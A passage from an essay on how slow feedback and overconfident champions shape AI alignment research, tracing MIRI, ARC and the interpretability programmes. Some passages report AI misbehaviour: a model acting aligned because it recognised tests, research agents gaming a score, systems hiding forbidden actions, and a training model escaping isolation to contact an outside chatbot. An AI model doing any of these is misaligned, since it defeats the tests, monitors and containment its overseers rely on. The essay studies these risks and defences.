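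Nobody has such a test for theories about AI systems far more capable than today's. Leike says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what models produce. Once they can't, they will have to improve scores on tests they can't inspect or fully trust.

### The models' assumptions, one by one

Mistaken beliefs last longer when results arrive less often. Suppose a researcher starts out believing in her agenda as firmly as if she had seen it succeed in eight of ten trials, but its true success rate is 30%. If the results match that rate, her estimate will fall to 50% after 15 results, which would take about six weeks at ten results a month and 15 years at one result a year.

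Feedback in alignment research can be fast or slow. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI research agents trained small models for about 30 minutes per experiment and could try hundreds of ideas. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably.

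Researchers may also get a result without knowing whether it is a success. They can't safely put a system in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers have to rely on proxies instead, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. They must then judge what the results imply about a more capable system, and their judgement may be systematically wrong.

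Several proxies can also be wrong together. Suppose ten studies all suggest that a system is safe. Each study would always suggest this if the system were safe, and would have a one in three chance of suggesting it if the system were unsafe. Someone who began with even odds and treated the studies as independent would put the chance that the system is unsafe at about 1 in 59,000. But suppose all ten studies rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, they would all suggest the system is safe whether or not it is. The chance that the system is unsafe is then about 1 in 11. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this kind of shared uncertainty, because researchers often don't know which assumptions their studies have in common.

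Some writers doubt that better measurement can solve the problem. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that for sufficiently complex objectives, measuring degrees of misalignment is impossible in principle, because anyone who could reliably measure the gap between a proxy and the real goal could use that measure to design a better proxy. That conclusion seems too strong in practice, since a test can show that one model deceives people less often than another without measuring everything that matters. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) is more hopeful about present models because they don't show very significant scheming, so people can use them to monitor one another. But if models began to scheme, it would be hard even to measure how aligned they were.

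*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* tries to gauge progress by comparing the person-years of effort that alignment may need with the effort behind steam engines and the Apollo programme. Its guess is that 10% to 20% of the work is done. Even if this is about right, it doesn't show which research agendas contributed, and a community needs to know that before it drops any of them.

Alignment researchers also share their results unevenly. Many post work on forums long before a journal would publish it, but companies keep some findings private. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organisations, has also kept some of its research secret. Researchers seldom write up failures, and when a failure stays hidden, an agenda's supporters don't have to explain what went wrong.

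Alignment research departs most from the assumption that people can undo their mistakes. Charlie Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes a trade-off between feedback that is direct and feedback that is safe. Testing a drug in a petri dish is safe but may not show how it affects people, while giving it to a patient shows this but may kill the patient. A company that wants an AI system to make money can test it with a virtual trading account, then a real one, and recover from most losses. Alignment researchers can't test a superintelligence by releasing it, because if it were misaligned, they couldn't correct it after the catastrophe.

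This matters less when a researcher is choosing what to work on. Stubbornness about a research topic does much less harm than stubbornness about whether a system is safe. If a researcher spends five years on a hopeless agenda, the field loses five years of her work, but if people rely on that agenda when they build a dangerous system, they may be unable to undo the mistake.

Finally, the field may not have time to reach agreement. In the simulations, stubborn and biased communities usually take longer to agree. A minority that would persuade everyone to adopt the right agenda in 15 years would help little if companies build the systems in five. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described growing dangers from AI's acceleration of the company's work and called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily.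 A slowdown would especially help agendas that take longer to produce results.

### Drift towards problems with quick results

When only some problems give quick results, researchers may concentrate on them whether or not they are the important ones. The alignment researcher John Wentworth made this complaint in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), comparing the field to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

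Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows even when the evidence people can see is misleading. Bob works on debate. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, realises she is getting nowhere and moves to AI governance. Bob has modest but tangible results, so he continues and funders continue to pay him. It is hard to measure whether Bob's work will help humanity survive, but easy to see that he is producing something. When this happens across the field, most people end up working on easy problems. Wentworth adds that many newcomers flinch from a hard problem within seconds of seeing no way to approach it, and later find reasons to work on something easier.

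Overconfidence might help here, since an Alice who believed too strongly in her approach might have stayed. But a calibrated Alice may have less reason to leave than it seems from the story. Suppose she gives her approach a 20% chance of being right, and that a right approach to a problem this hard takes about five years on average to show its first sign of progress. Even if she is right, she has only about a 10% chance of seeing that sign within six months, so six months without one should lower her estimate only to about 18%.

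If she hasn't found a specific reason why the approach must fail, she is more likely to leave because she is discouraged or because her grant has run out. Overconfidence might protect her from discouragement, but it wouldn't renew her grant. A funder willing to wait five years could help with both, without her misjudging anything.

Wentworth's critics replied that much of this supposed streetlighting is sensible, because people should work where they can make progress. Some also thought that alignment researchers had lost about as much by persisting with unproductive agendas as by choosing easy ones. Theorists disagree about which problems are hard, so someone who refuses to be distracted may spend years on a problem that turns out not to matter. An observer often can't tell whether researchers who change direction are drifting towards easier problems or using good judgement. Either could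 explain the change described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, in which a team that studies the inner workings of models turned to tasks it could test on today's systems.

### Letting many schools grow

Others in the field have argued that if evidence is dangerous to collect and every existing theory has deep flaws, alignment researchers should let many schools of thought develop without demanding much evidence from any of them. They point to the many incompatible interpretations of quantum mechanics, and argue that extra schools need not add risk as long as they stay theoretical.

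Physicists have argued about the interpretation of quantum mechanics for about a century without settling it, but this has done little harm because they mostly agree on what their experiments will show. Rival schools of alignment, by contrast, may disagree about whether a particular system is safe to build.

The models that favour variety also rely on evidence to eventually remove the bad ideas. Suppose there are ten agendas and exactly one would work. A field that pursues all ten but can't tell which one works has a 10% chance of relying on the right one, no better than if it had picked one at random at the start. More agendas make it more likely that somebody has the answer, but don't help anyone else recognise it. If the field can't recognise the answer, transient diversity becomes permanent, much like the lasting camps Zollman warns about.

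The case for many schools is therefore strongest when each school can say what evidence would count against its views. For example, a theory about far more capable systems might also predict how today's models will behave in situations that differ from their training. Testing this prediction would test the theory only indirectly, but it would give outsiders some reason to move people and money from one school to another. A school that makes no such predictions could still be right, but outsiders can't learn much from its confidence.

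### Who stays when feedback is weak

Weak feedback may also affect who works in the field. Wei Dai, whose post *Individual vs group epistemic rationality* defended a spread of confidence levels within groups, also argued in 2015 that if society rewards research with money or status, overconfident people will accept less of either and get the jobs.

Suppose two researchers could each earn $200,000 a year elsewhere, and each would value being part of a successful agenda at $400,000 a year. The first thinks the agenda has a 10% chance of success, so would join for a salary of $160,000. The second thinks the chance is 40%, so would join for $40,000. An employer with a small budget will hire the second, even if the first researcher's estimate is correct.

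Another commenter objected that this would make almost everyone overconfident, including people who run pizza parlours. Dai agreed that the argument needed to compare people's confidence in their scientific ideas with their confidence in their other skills. Someone who overrates her pizza parlour soon finds out from her customers, but feedback in theoretical science is slower and weaker, so a researcher can overrate her theory for longer. Dai expected people who work on decision theory, or at MIRI, to be more overconfident than average.

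Nobody seems to have tested this prediction. Dai noted that selection would also favour other traits that make people keen to do research, such as curiosity, so a researcher who accepts low pay isn't necessarily overconfident. Selection will probably be weaker where alignment jobs pay as well as the alternatives. But if Dai is right, the areas with the weakest feedback already have a disproportionate number of overconfident people, and funders don't need to look for more.

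### Whether AI research agents shorten the wait

AI agents can already speed up alignment research that has a clear score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of nine agents a problem that stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The agents had to train a stronger model using only a weaker model's supervision. A score of 0 meant the stronger model did no better than the weaker one, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had been trained on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days.

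The experiment also tested giving each agent a short instruction with a different, loosely defined research direction. The team with assigned directions explored more, improved faster and finished with a higher score than a team without them, which soon settled on a few approaches. But when Chen and colleagues gave five agents different ideas from human researchers, the agents did no better, and teams that explored more broadly didn't get higher scores. On sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach, yet the agents still beat the best human proposal.

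Fast results can also be misleading. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on a production-scale model, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Some agents also gamed the score, for instance by submitting different answers to the same question to see which one raised it. But agents record every failed attempt, which could partly make up for researchers' habit of not publishing failures.

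Agents could make feedback worse on questions without a trustworthy score. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training agents to win human approval will concentrate their errors where reviewers are least likely to notice them. Agents can also produce work faster than people can check it. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get.

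Carlsmith is more optimistic. Carlsmith thinks agents could do much of the alignment research that people can test, including research on how to judge the work people can't test. Success depends on whether methods that work on questions people can test also work on those they can't. Bowkis and colleagues suggest trying such methods on finished research projects that a model has never seen but whose outcomes people already know.

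## Alignment agendas and the people who kept them going

When experiments can't settle which alignment agendas work, an agenda lasts about as long as its leaders and funders want it to. Four agendas have public histories long enough to follow: the mathematical study of agency at MIRI, heuristic arguments at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and separate programs at Anthropic and Google DeepMind in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's internal workings. These histories can show how leaders gave up, what they left behind and whether other people then gave up too. But all four agendas became well known, so they are not a fair sample for judging how often a champion's persistence pays off.

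We can learn much less from such histories about how confident anyone privately was, because founders have reason to sound hopeful when they are recruiting and grim when they want governments to halt AI development.

### Mathematical foundations of agency at MIRI

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. He wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because he assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He then decided he had been completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003, as MIRI (2024) recounts in a strategy update.

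From 2013 MIRI's main research was agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner with goals would behave. For example, such a reasoner has to think about a world that includes itself and decide whether it can trust a smarter successor. MIRI hoped that understanding these problems in the abstract would let researchers design a powerful AI system whose goals would stay as intended. In 2016 MIRI researchers published logical induction, a method for giving sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. This was real progress in theory, but it didn't provide a way to train a safe neural network.

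In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to a new programme that involved much more engineering. Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote in December 2020 that this programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not include MIRI's agent foundations work in this judgment, and the team doing that work stayed the same size, though MIRI made no effort to expand it.

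The larger change came in 2023, when MIRI's leaders began to put policy and public communication ahead of research. They had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and the public had been more receptive to their warnings than they expected. Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed in a footnote to the strategy update, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer term. Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, reports that Malo Bourgon replaced Soares as chief executive around the time of this change.

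By the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) was telling supporters that alignment research had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023 and expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024, so it had mainly changed what it spent money on, rather than how much it spent.

MIRI's leaders weren't stubborn champions of their own ideas, since they dropped a founding idea and then two main research programmes. But they may have been overconfident in their pessimism. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. A commenter on the strategy update replied that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to form an original line of attack on alignment, and that many of them shared similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that nobody could succeed. The commenter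 compared them with late nineteenth-century physicists, who were so committed to absolute rest that they spent decades searching for the ether. If this is right, MIRI's leaders were overprecise about how hard the problem is, and this discouraged exploration.

### Heuristic arguments at the Alignment Research Center

Paul Christiano founded ARC in 2021, after leading work on aligning language models at OpenAI. ARC first worked on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that Wentworth's imaginary Alice gave up on. Christiano's method was to propose a solution, look for a plausible story in which it fails, and start again if he found one. Someone who works this way abandons particular ideas quickly, even if he pursues the same aim for years.

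ARC then turned to heuristic arguments, which resemble proofs but let the reasoner assume two things are unrelated until someone points out a connection. Suppose a model produces a harmful output only when two internal conditions hold, and each holds for one input in 1,000. The first estimate is that both hold for one input in a million. If someone notices that both conditions depend on the same earlier part of the network, the estimate goes up.

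ARC hoped that computers could eventually find such arguments for an entire network. Without understanding the network in detail, people could then estimate the risk of behaviour too rare to appear in testing, or notice when a model gives a normal-looking answer for an abnormal reason. Sceptics doubted this because progress in deep learning has come mostly from experiments rather than mathematics.

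In an early test in 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, both working with ARC, compared ways of estimating how often small language models produce a rare output. Extrapolating from the models' internal activity, which is closer to ARC's theory, worked better than simple sampling but worse than searching for inputs likely to produce the output.

Christiano, who founded the agenda, left in 2024 to lead safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and others at ARC continued the work without his daily involvement. His choice of such an ambitious problem doesn't show how likely he thought he was to solve it.

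### Interpretability at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Mechanistic interpretability attracted many more people. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes one early hope that researchers would reverse-engineer a model so fully that they could say for sure it contained no deception.

One obstacle was that single neurons often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image-recognition network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that when a network has fewer neurons than concepts, unrelated concepts share neurons. Researchers tried to separate the concepts with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the first one's activity as a mixture of a few items from a very long list, then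 rebuilds the activity from those items. Ideally, each item stands for one concept that a person can name.

In October 2023, Anthropic's team, including the field's best-known champion, Chris Olah, reported promising results from this method on a tiny language model. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah and four colleagues advertised jobs in a field they described as small but growing quite quickly. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. People set public goals partly to motivate others, so this one doesn't show how likely Amodei or Olah thought it was to be met.

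Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, at first mostly trying to rebuild a model's activity more accurately from fewer items. Nanda doesn't think he learned much in the first half of that year, because nobody knew how accurate the reconstruction needed to be. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues then tried using the autoencoders to detect prompts from users with harmful intentions, a task with clear right answers. Some prompts included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. The team trained its detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others.

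The simplest detector, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of all the numbers that make up the model's activity at one point. It was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A detector that used a single feature from the sparse autoencoder couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features fit them, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The comparison slightly favoured the linear probes, because the team had already used sparse autoencoders to find and remove misleading patterns in the data.

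After publishing these results in 2025, the team stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders and suggested that the field had over-invested in them. One poor result would not have persuaded them, but other studies had similar findings. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler tools could match several of the autoencoders' apparent successes. This evidence wasn't fully independent, since Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both projects.

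The researchers admit in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but they still looked for evidence against SAEs and published what they found. Promising results kept disappearing when they tried hard to find a better method to compare against.

A later experiment helps explain why the tool had looked so good. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested it on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The simulated scientists in Louis and Dubova's model made a similar mistake when they judged theories by their fit to the data already collected.

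By late 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own. The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then finds a "proxy task" on today's models that would show whether a method helps. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but they aim to stop after two weeks and look for a proxy task.

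The team's main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, but largely because it could tell it was being tested. Researchers compared the model's internal activity on a prompt about testing with that on a contrasting prompt, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The method needed only one pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Google DeepMind doesn't rule out that full reverse-engineering could work with more time, and describes it as one bet among several.

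Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing what models are doing.

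A complete account had proved difficult, but most of the reasons Lindsey gives concern what was needed. Models have become better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor what models write may catch less. AI systems had also attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needed to find out why.

A newer tool describes a network's internal activity in words instead of trying to list the network's parts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to write the descriptions and another to rebuild the activity from them. Anthropic used the descriptions when it checked Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model had recognised a test without mentioning it. Kantamneni had switched to this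 method within about a year of leading the disappointing study of sparse autoencoders. Tools that turn activity into text now support monitors that Anthropic runs on its models, though the team doesn't think they are reliable enough to be the main defence.

The ambitious agenda survived elsewhere. Nick Cammarata had helped pioneer the study of individual neurons at OpenAI, then spent years pessimistic about it. In October 2026, by then at the start-up Goodfire, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition had been the wrong explanation for the famous image network. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), he thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. He also reports that ordinary design improvements make 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. If he is right, much of the field had spent years trying to solve a problem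 that didn't exist.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) later found that neurons in language models have concise descriptions and behave predictably. Critics of Cammarata's essay remain unconvinced. Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch, and ARC's Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Cammarata himself calls it a working hypothesis. He had long doubted the agenda before reviving it, so his case doesn't show that an agenda needs someone who never stops believing in it.

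### Recruits, by-products and crowding

Champions of alignment agendas clearly attracted other people to the work. In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for ideas on eliciting latent knowledge, received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. MIRI had set out in 2013 to do its own alignment research and to help such research start elsewhere.

The agendas also produced things their champions weren't mainly looking for. Sparse autoencoders turned out to be good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, and the tests in which they performed poorly showed that linear probes could monitor models with little compute. ARC's team for evaluating AI models became METR, a separate organisation that now assesses leading companies' systems. These benefits make a failed agenda less wasteful, but researchers didn't have to overrate the agenda to get them.

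It is harder to judge whether interpretability crowded out other work. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* complained that the approach had dominated for years, that its disappointing outcome was foreseeable, and that the community had worshipped geniuses such as Olah. The loss to other agendas depends on how many of interpretability's recruits would otherwise have joined them, which nobody seems to have counted. If 100 people joined interpretability and 80 of them would never have worked on alignment without it, other agendas lost 20 people. If all 100 would have joined other agendas, the loss was 100.

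Champions of alignment agendas haven't been especially slow to abandon them. MIRI's leaders lost hope in their 2017 programme within about three years, and Google DeepMind's team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders about a year and a half after Anthropic's first promising results. Joseph Weber, by comparison, defended his gravitational-wave detections for a quarter of a century. The difference is possibly because MIRI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic kept funding other work, so people could change their minds without giving up their jobs. Researchers took longer to give up the larger goal of complete understanding, perhaps because no single experiment could show that it was out of reach.

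### When a champion gives up

A research agenda kept going by a champion's confidence might end when that champion loses hope. Some alignment researchers think this happened to agent foundations. In their view, when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that anything similar must also be doomed. MIRI's extreme pessimism may also have reduced people's motivation, since someone who believes all research will come too late has little reason to do any.

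A champion's departure is evidence against her agenda, and the strength of that evidence depends on why she left. Suppose an outsider gives an agenda a 20% chance of working. If champions quit 80% of agendas that would fail and 40% of those that would work, the outsider's estimate should fall to about 11% when this champion quits. If she is stubborn, and would quit only 50% of agendas that would fail and 10% of those that would work, the estimate should fall to about 5%. Researchers in a field that relies on stubborn champions therefore have good reason to be discouraged when one leaves.

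But suppose the champion quits because she thinks dangerous AI will arrive before anyone can finish the theory. She would have quit whether or not the theory was sound, so the outsider's 20% shouldn't change. MIRI's stated reasons were largely of this kind. In a 2023 poll, most of its researchers expected artificial general intelligence within ten years. Someone who expected it later, or who thought governments might delay it, could accept everything MIRI said about speed and still work on agent foundations.

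Any of three other factors could also have shrunk agent foundations, even if MIRI's pessimism had driven no one away. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, leaves out agent foundations because the work isn't yet mature enough for the company to be confident that it will help. The plan leaves out the science of deep learning for the same reason, although no famous champion of that field had declared defeat. MIRI had also moved its main effort away from agent foundations in 2017, and language models have since given researchers much more to experiment on.

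The other cases are a weak comparison. ARC's work continued after Christiano left, and ambitious interpretability had new defenders within a year of Google DeepMind turning away from it. A better test would be to count how many people began work on agent foundations each year before and after MIRI's announcement, compare the counts with those for another theoretical agenda, and ask the people who left why they did.

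Despair could also do slower damage. Another commenter on Google DeepMind's announcement thought that the "old guard", including MIRI and Christiano, had once aimed at a fundamental understanding of intelligence and at least knew what they had given up, whereas newcomers might give up on it without ever learning that they could try. Someone replied that many researchers believe modest, practical steps can greatly reduce the risk, and that most progress in the world happens this way. These researchers haven't despaired of the older goal, because they never thought safety depended on it.

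### Variety from separate intuitions

Some alignment researchers think the field will explore a variety of approaches even if nobody is overconfident. A huge number of approaches are possible, and few people can make progress on any of them without an intuition to guide them, so each new person with such an intuition will probably try something new. In the problem of the ten researchers, by contrast, everyone ranked the same two agendas in the same order. Calibrated people with different intuitions may also keep disagreeing after they talk, because an intuition can rest on experience that is hard to put into words.

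Some people who take this view want more researchers to make bets that they themselves openly describe as unlikely to succeed. Their reason is that nobody can tell in advance which directions will succeed, and much of the field could later move to whichever bet had done best. They want researchers to be bold, but don't ask them to misjudge the odds.

The four cases give some reason to doubt that intuitions vary enough. Much of the interpretability field, including Cammarata, became convinced of superposition, and many people then adopted the same tool. The few who tried original approaches to alignment also tended to share a background. Pursuing separate directions may not save time. If every approach needs 30 years of work, starting ten at once makes it more likely that one succeeds, but the first success would still take 30 years.

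A person's intuition also has no effect on the field unless she can afford to follow it. One researcher who talks to many newcomers reports that most have their own research ideas but believe they must fit into someone else's agenda to get paid. The researcher suspects this is true for anyone without exceptional connections or communication skills.

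## From confidence in one agenda to complacency about AI risk

A researcher who needs money for an unusual idea has a reason to sound sure of it. Her exaggeration does little harm if only a funder hears it and allows for it. The danger is that she, or people who listen to her, will turn confidence in one agenda into a judgement about AI risk as a whole.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose there are ten alignment agendas, each with an independent 3% chance of working. The chance that all ten fail is 0.97^10, or 74%, so the chance that at least one works is 26%. A champion of one agenda gives it a 30% chance and agrees with everyone else about the other nine, so she puts the chance that at least one works at 47%. If every agenda has a champion like her, an outsider who believes each champion about her own agenda will put the chance that at least one works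 at 97%.

The champion's estimate for the field is about 20 percentage points too high, and the outsider's is about 70 points too high. A government that let a company build a dangerous system only when the chance that every agenda fails was below 5% would still stop the company if it used the champion's figures, but would let it go ahead if it used the outsider's. In this example, most of the danger comes from how people add up the champions' claims.

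### When the agendas share an assumption

Real agendas are unlikely to be independent. Suppose all ten rely on the assumption that methods tested on today's models will also work on far more capable ones, and this assumption has a 10% chance of being true. If it is true, each agenda has a 30% chance of working, independently of the others. If it is false, they all fail. Each agenda still has a 3% chance of working overall, but the chance that at least one works drops from 26% to just under 10%. Even 100 such agendas could not raise that chance above 10%.

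A shared assumption also changes the effect of a champion's mistake. If she gives her agenda 30% because she is certain of the assumption, she should give the other nine 30% as well, and she will conclude on her own that there is a 97% chance at least one will succeed. But an outsider who believes that the agendas will all succeed or all fail together would get only 30% from the same ten claims. And if at most one agenda can work, the champions' claims add up to 300%, so the outsider should at least notice that they can't all be right.

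A working agenda doesn't guarantee safety either, because people have to recognise that it works and companies have to use it in time. If there is a 50% chance that both happen, the calibrated estimate falls from 26% to 13%, the champion's from 47% to 23%, and the outsider's from 97% to 49%. Someone can therefore be very hopeful about alignment research and still think the overall risk is high.

### Where complacency could do harm

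Governments are in much the same position as the outsider. Officials who want to know about an agenda will probably ask the people who work on it, and few officials can check the answers. South Africa's government had similar difficulty checking Peter Duesberg's claims about HIV, although he was denying a danger rather than promising a solution.

Researchers may be overconfident about a single safety test used to decide whether to release a model. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous and a test misses 20% of the dangerous ones, but the team that invented the test thinks it misses only 2%. If every safe model passes, a model that passes has a 2.2% chance of being dangerous, but the team will estimate 0.2%.

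Complacency could also affect career choices. In the example with independent agendas, a newcomer who started an eleventh agenda with a 3% chance of working would raise the field's chance of success by 2.2 percentage points. If she believed the outsider's estimate of 97%, she would expect to add less than a tenth of a point, and might reasonably choose another career. Members of the public who believed the same estimate would have less reason to support regulation.

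Some people in AI safety suspect another source of complacency, the incentives of the leading AI companies. They estimate that more than half of the field's talent works at these companies, and they think the field's general sense of how hard alignment is depends heavily on those incentives. If so, people with no favourite agenda could become complacent too, and discouraging overconfident champions would not help much.

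### Missing evidence

No published survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare alignment researchers' estimates of overall risk by agenda or employer. Nobody seems to have tested whether researchers' optimism about their own projects spreads to their wider judgements.

The NeurIPS study gives a slight reason to doubt that confidence in one agenda leads to complacency about AI risk. Authors greatly overrated their own papers' chances of acceptance even though they knew that the conference rejects most papers. People can evidently be very hopeful about their own work without concluding that everyone else's will succeed. But nobody knows what share of alignment agendas work, so alignment researchers may have to judge the field partly by how their own work is going.

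Surveys of a company's own staff are hard to interpret. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low, relying partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people seldom give calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

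Even a survey that did compare employers would not by itself show whether working at an AI company makes researchers more hopeful. If researchers at AI companies gave lower estimates of risk than independent researchers, the reason might be that people who were already hopeful were more willing to take those jobs.

An experiment could separate these explanations. A training programme for new alignment researchers could take applicants who were equally willing to work on either of two agendas and randomly assign each to one. Before starting and again a year later, participants would estimate the probability that each agenda would work, that any agenda would work, and that AI would cause a catastrophe. If they grew more optimistic about their own agenda but no less worried about catastrophe, their optimism would not be spreading to their view of AI risk. If their estimates of the risk of catastrophe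 also fell, the experimenters would need to check whether the cause was good news about their agenda that the other group had not heard.

### Champions who stay worried

Several people have worked on an alignment agenda for years and remained very worried, with MIRI's leaders the clearest example. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, went on a podcast in November 2026 to warn about how soon superintelligent AI might arrive. Anthropic's interpretability team doesn't consider the monitoring tools it works on reliable enough to be the main defence.

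Some recent statements by the heads of AI companies raise concern about AI, even though these people have more reason than most to reassure the public. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes two from 30 November. Dario Amodei, who had set a hopeful goal for interpretability in 2025, promised that after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it to make future models more capable, partly to give people time to study it. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond people's control if it were far beyond their understanding. They argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

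These cases show that people can back an agenda without becoming complacent, but backing it may still make them less worried. The champion in the illustration still thinks it slightly more likely than not that all ten agendas will fail. She would sound worried in an interview, although her estimate of the danger is about 20 points too low. Worry is also a common reason for working on alignment, so many champions probably started with high estimates. A fall from 80% to 60% would be hard for others to notice.

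### Separating explorers from advisers

One safeguard is to have different people explore new ideas and advise on existing ones. An explorer has to produce and test ideas quickly, without waiting for anyone's approval, and a little overconfidence may help her do it. An adviser has to assign accurate probabilities to existing ideas, so her advice gets worse if she talks herself into optimism to stay motivated. One person could try to do both jobs by keeping her own impression of an agenda separate from her all-things-considered view, but using different people is safer because it doesn't depend on her discipline.

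Advisers still need to hear from explorers, who know the most about their own agendas, and in a small field many advisers will be their friends or former colleagues. An adviser can get some of that knowledge without the optimism by asking explorers about agendas other than their own. Suppose she asks all ten champions in the independent example about all ten agendas. If she averages their answers, she gives each agenda a 5.7% chance of working, and the chance that at least one works is 44% instead of 97%. If she leaves out each champion's answer about her own agenda, she gets the correct 26%.

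This works so well only because the champions judge one another's agendas correctly. If they all gave their rivals' work 1%, the same method would give an estimate of 10%, which is too pessimistic. An adviser should therefore also ask what result would show that an agenda had failed, and check later whether it occurred.

### Written safety cases

A company can also require a written argument before it takes a risk. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases, which are comprehensive, structured arguments about risk, based on evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, its November account, the company described introducing safety cases and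 requiring one review before staff can use a research model in their ordinary work and another before release.

Writing the argument down makes it easier to find a shared assumption. A champion who had to justify her 30% would have to state her assumption that today's methods will carry over to more capable systems, and a reader could ask why she was so sure of it. But a hopeful author tends to choose hopeful evidence, and a long document can make a weak argument look thorough. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems become more complex in unexpected ways as they grow more capable. A company could reduce the author's influence by paying a second team to argue that the system is unsafe and letting a third group decide.

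The people who decide on safeguards may have their own reasons for optimism. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards for dangerous capabilities, senior leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The company that wants to release the model therefore still makes the decision, even though the researcher who invented the safety method does not.

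OpenAI also uses some protections that don't depend on confidence in alignment. A Japanese news report on the November document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that during research the company relies mainly on isolating and monitoring its models because it can't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. In September a model in training got past the isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI relies more on alignment once staff or customers use a model outside isolation, so overconfidence about an alignment method is more dangerous then than during research.

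### Outside reviewers

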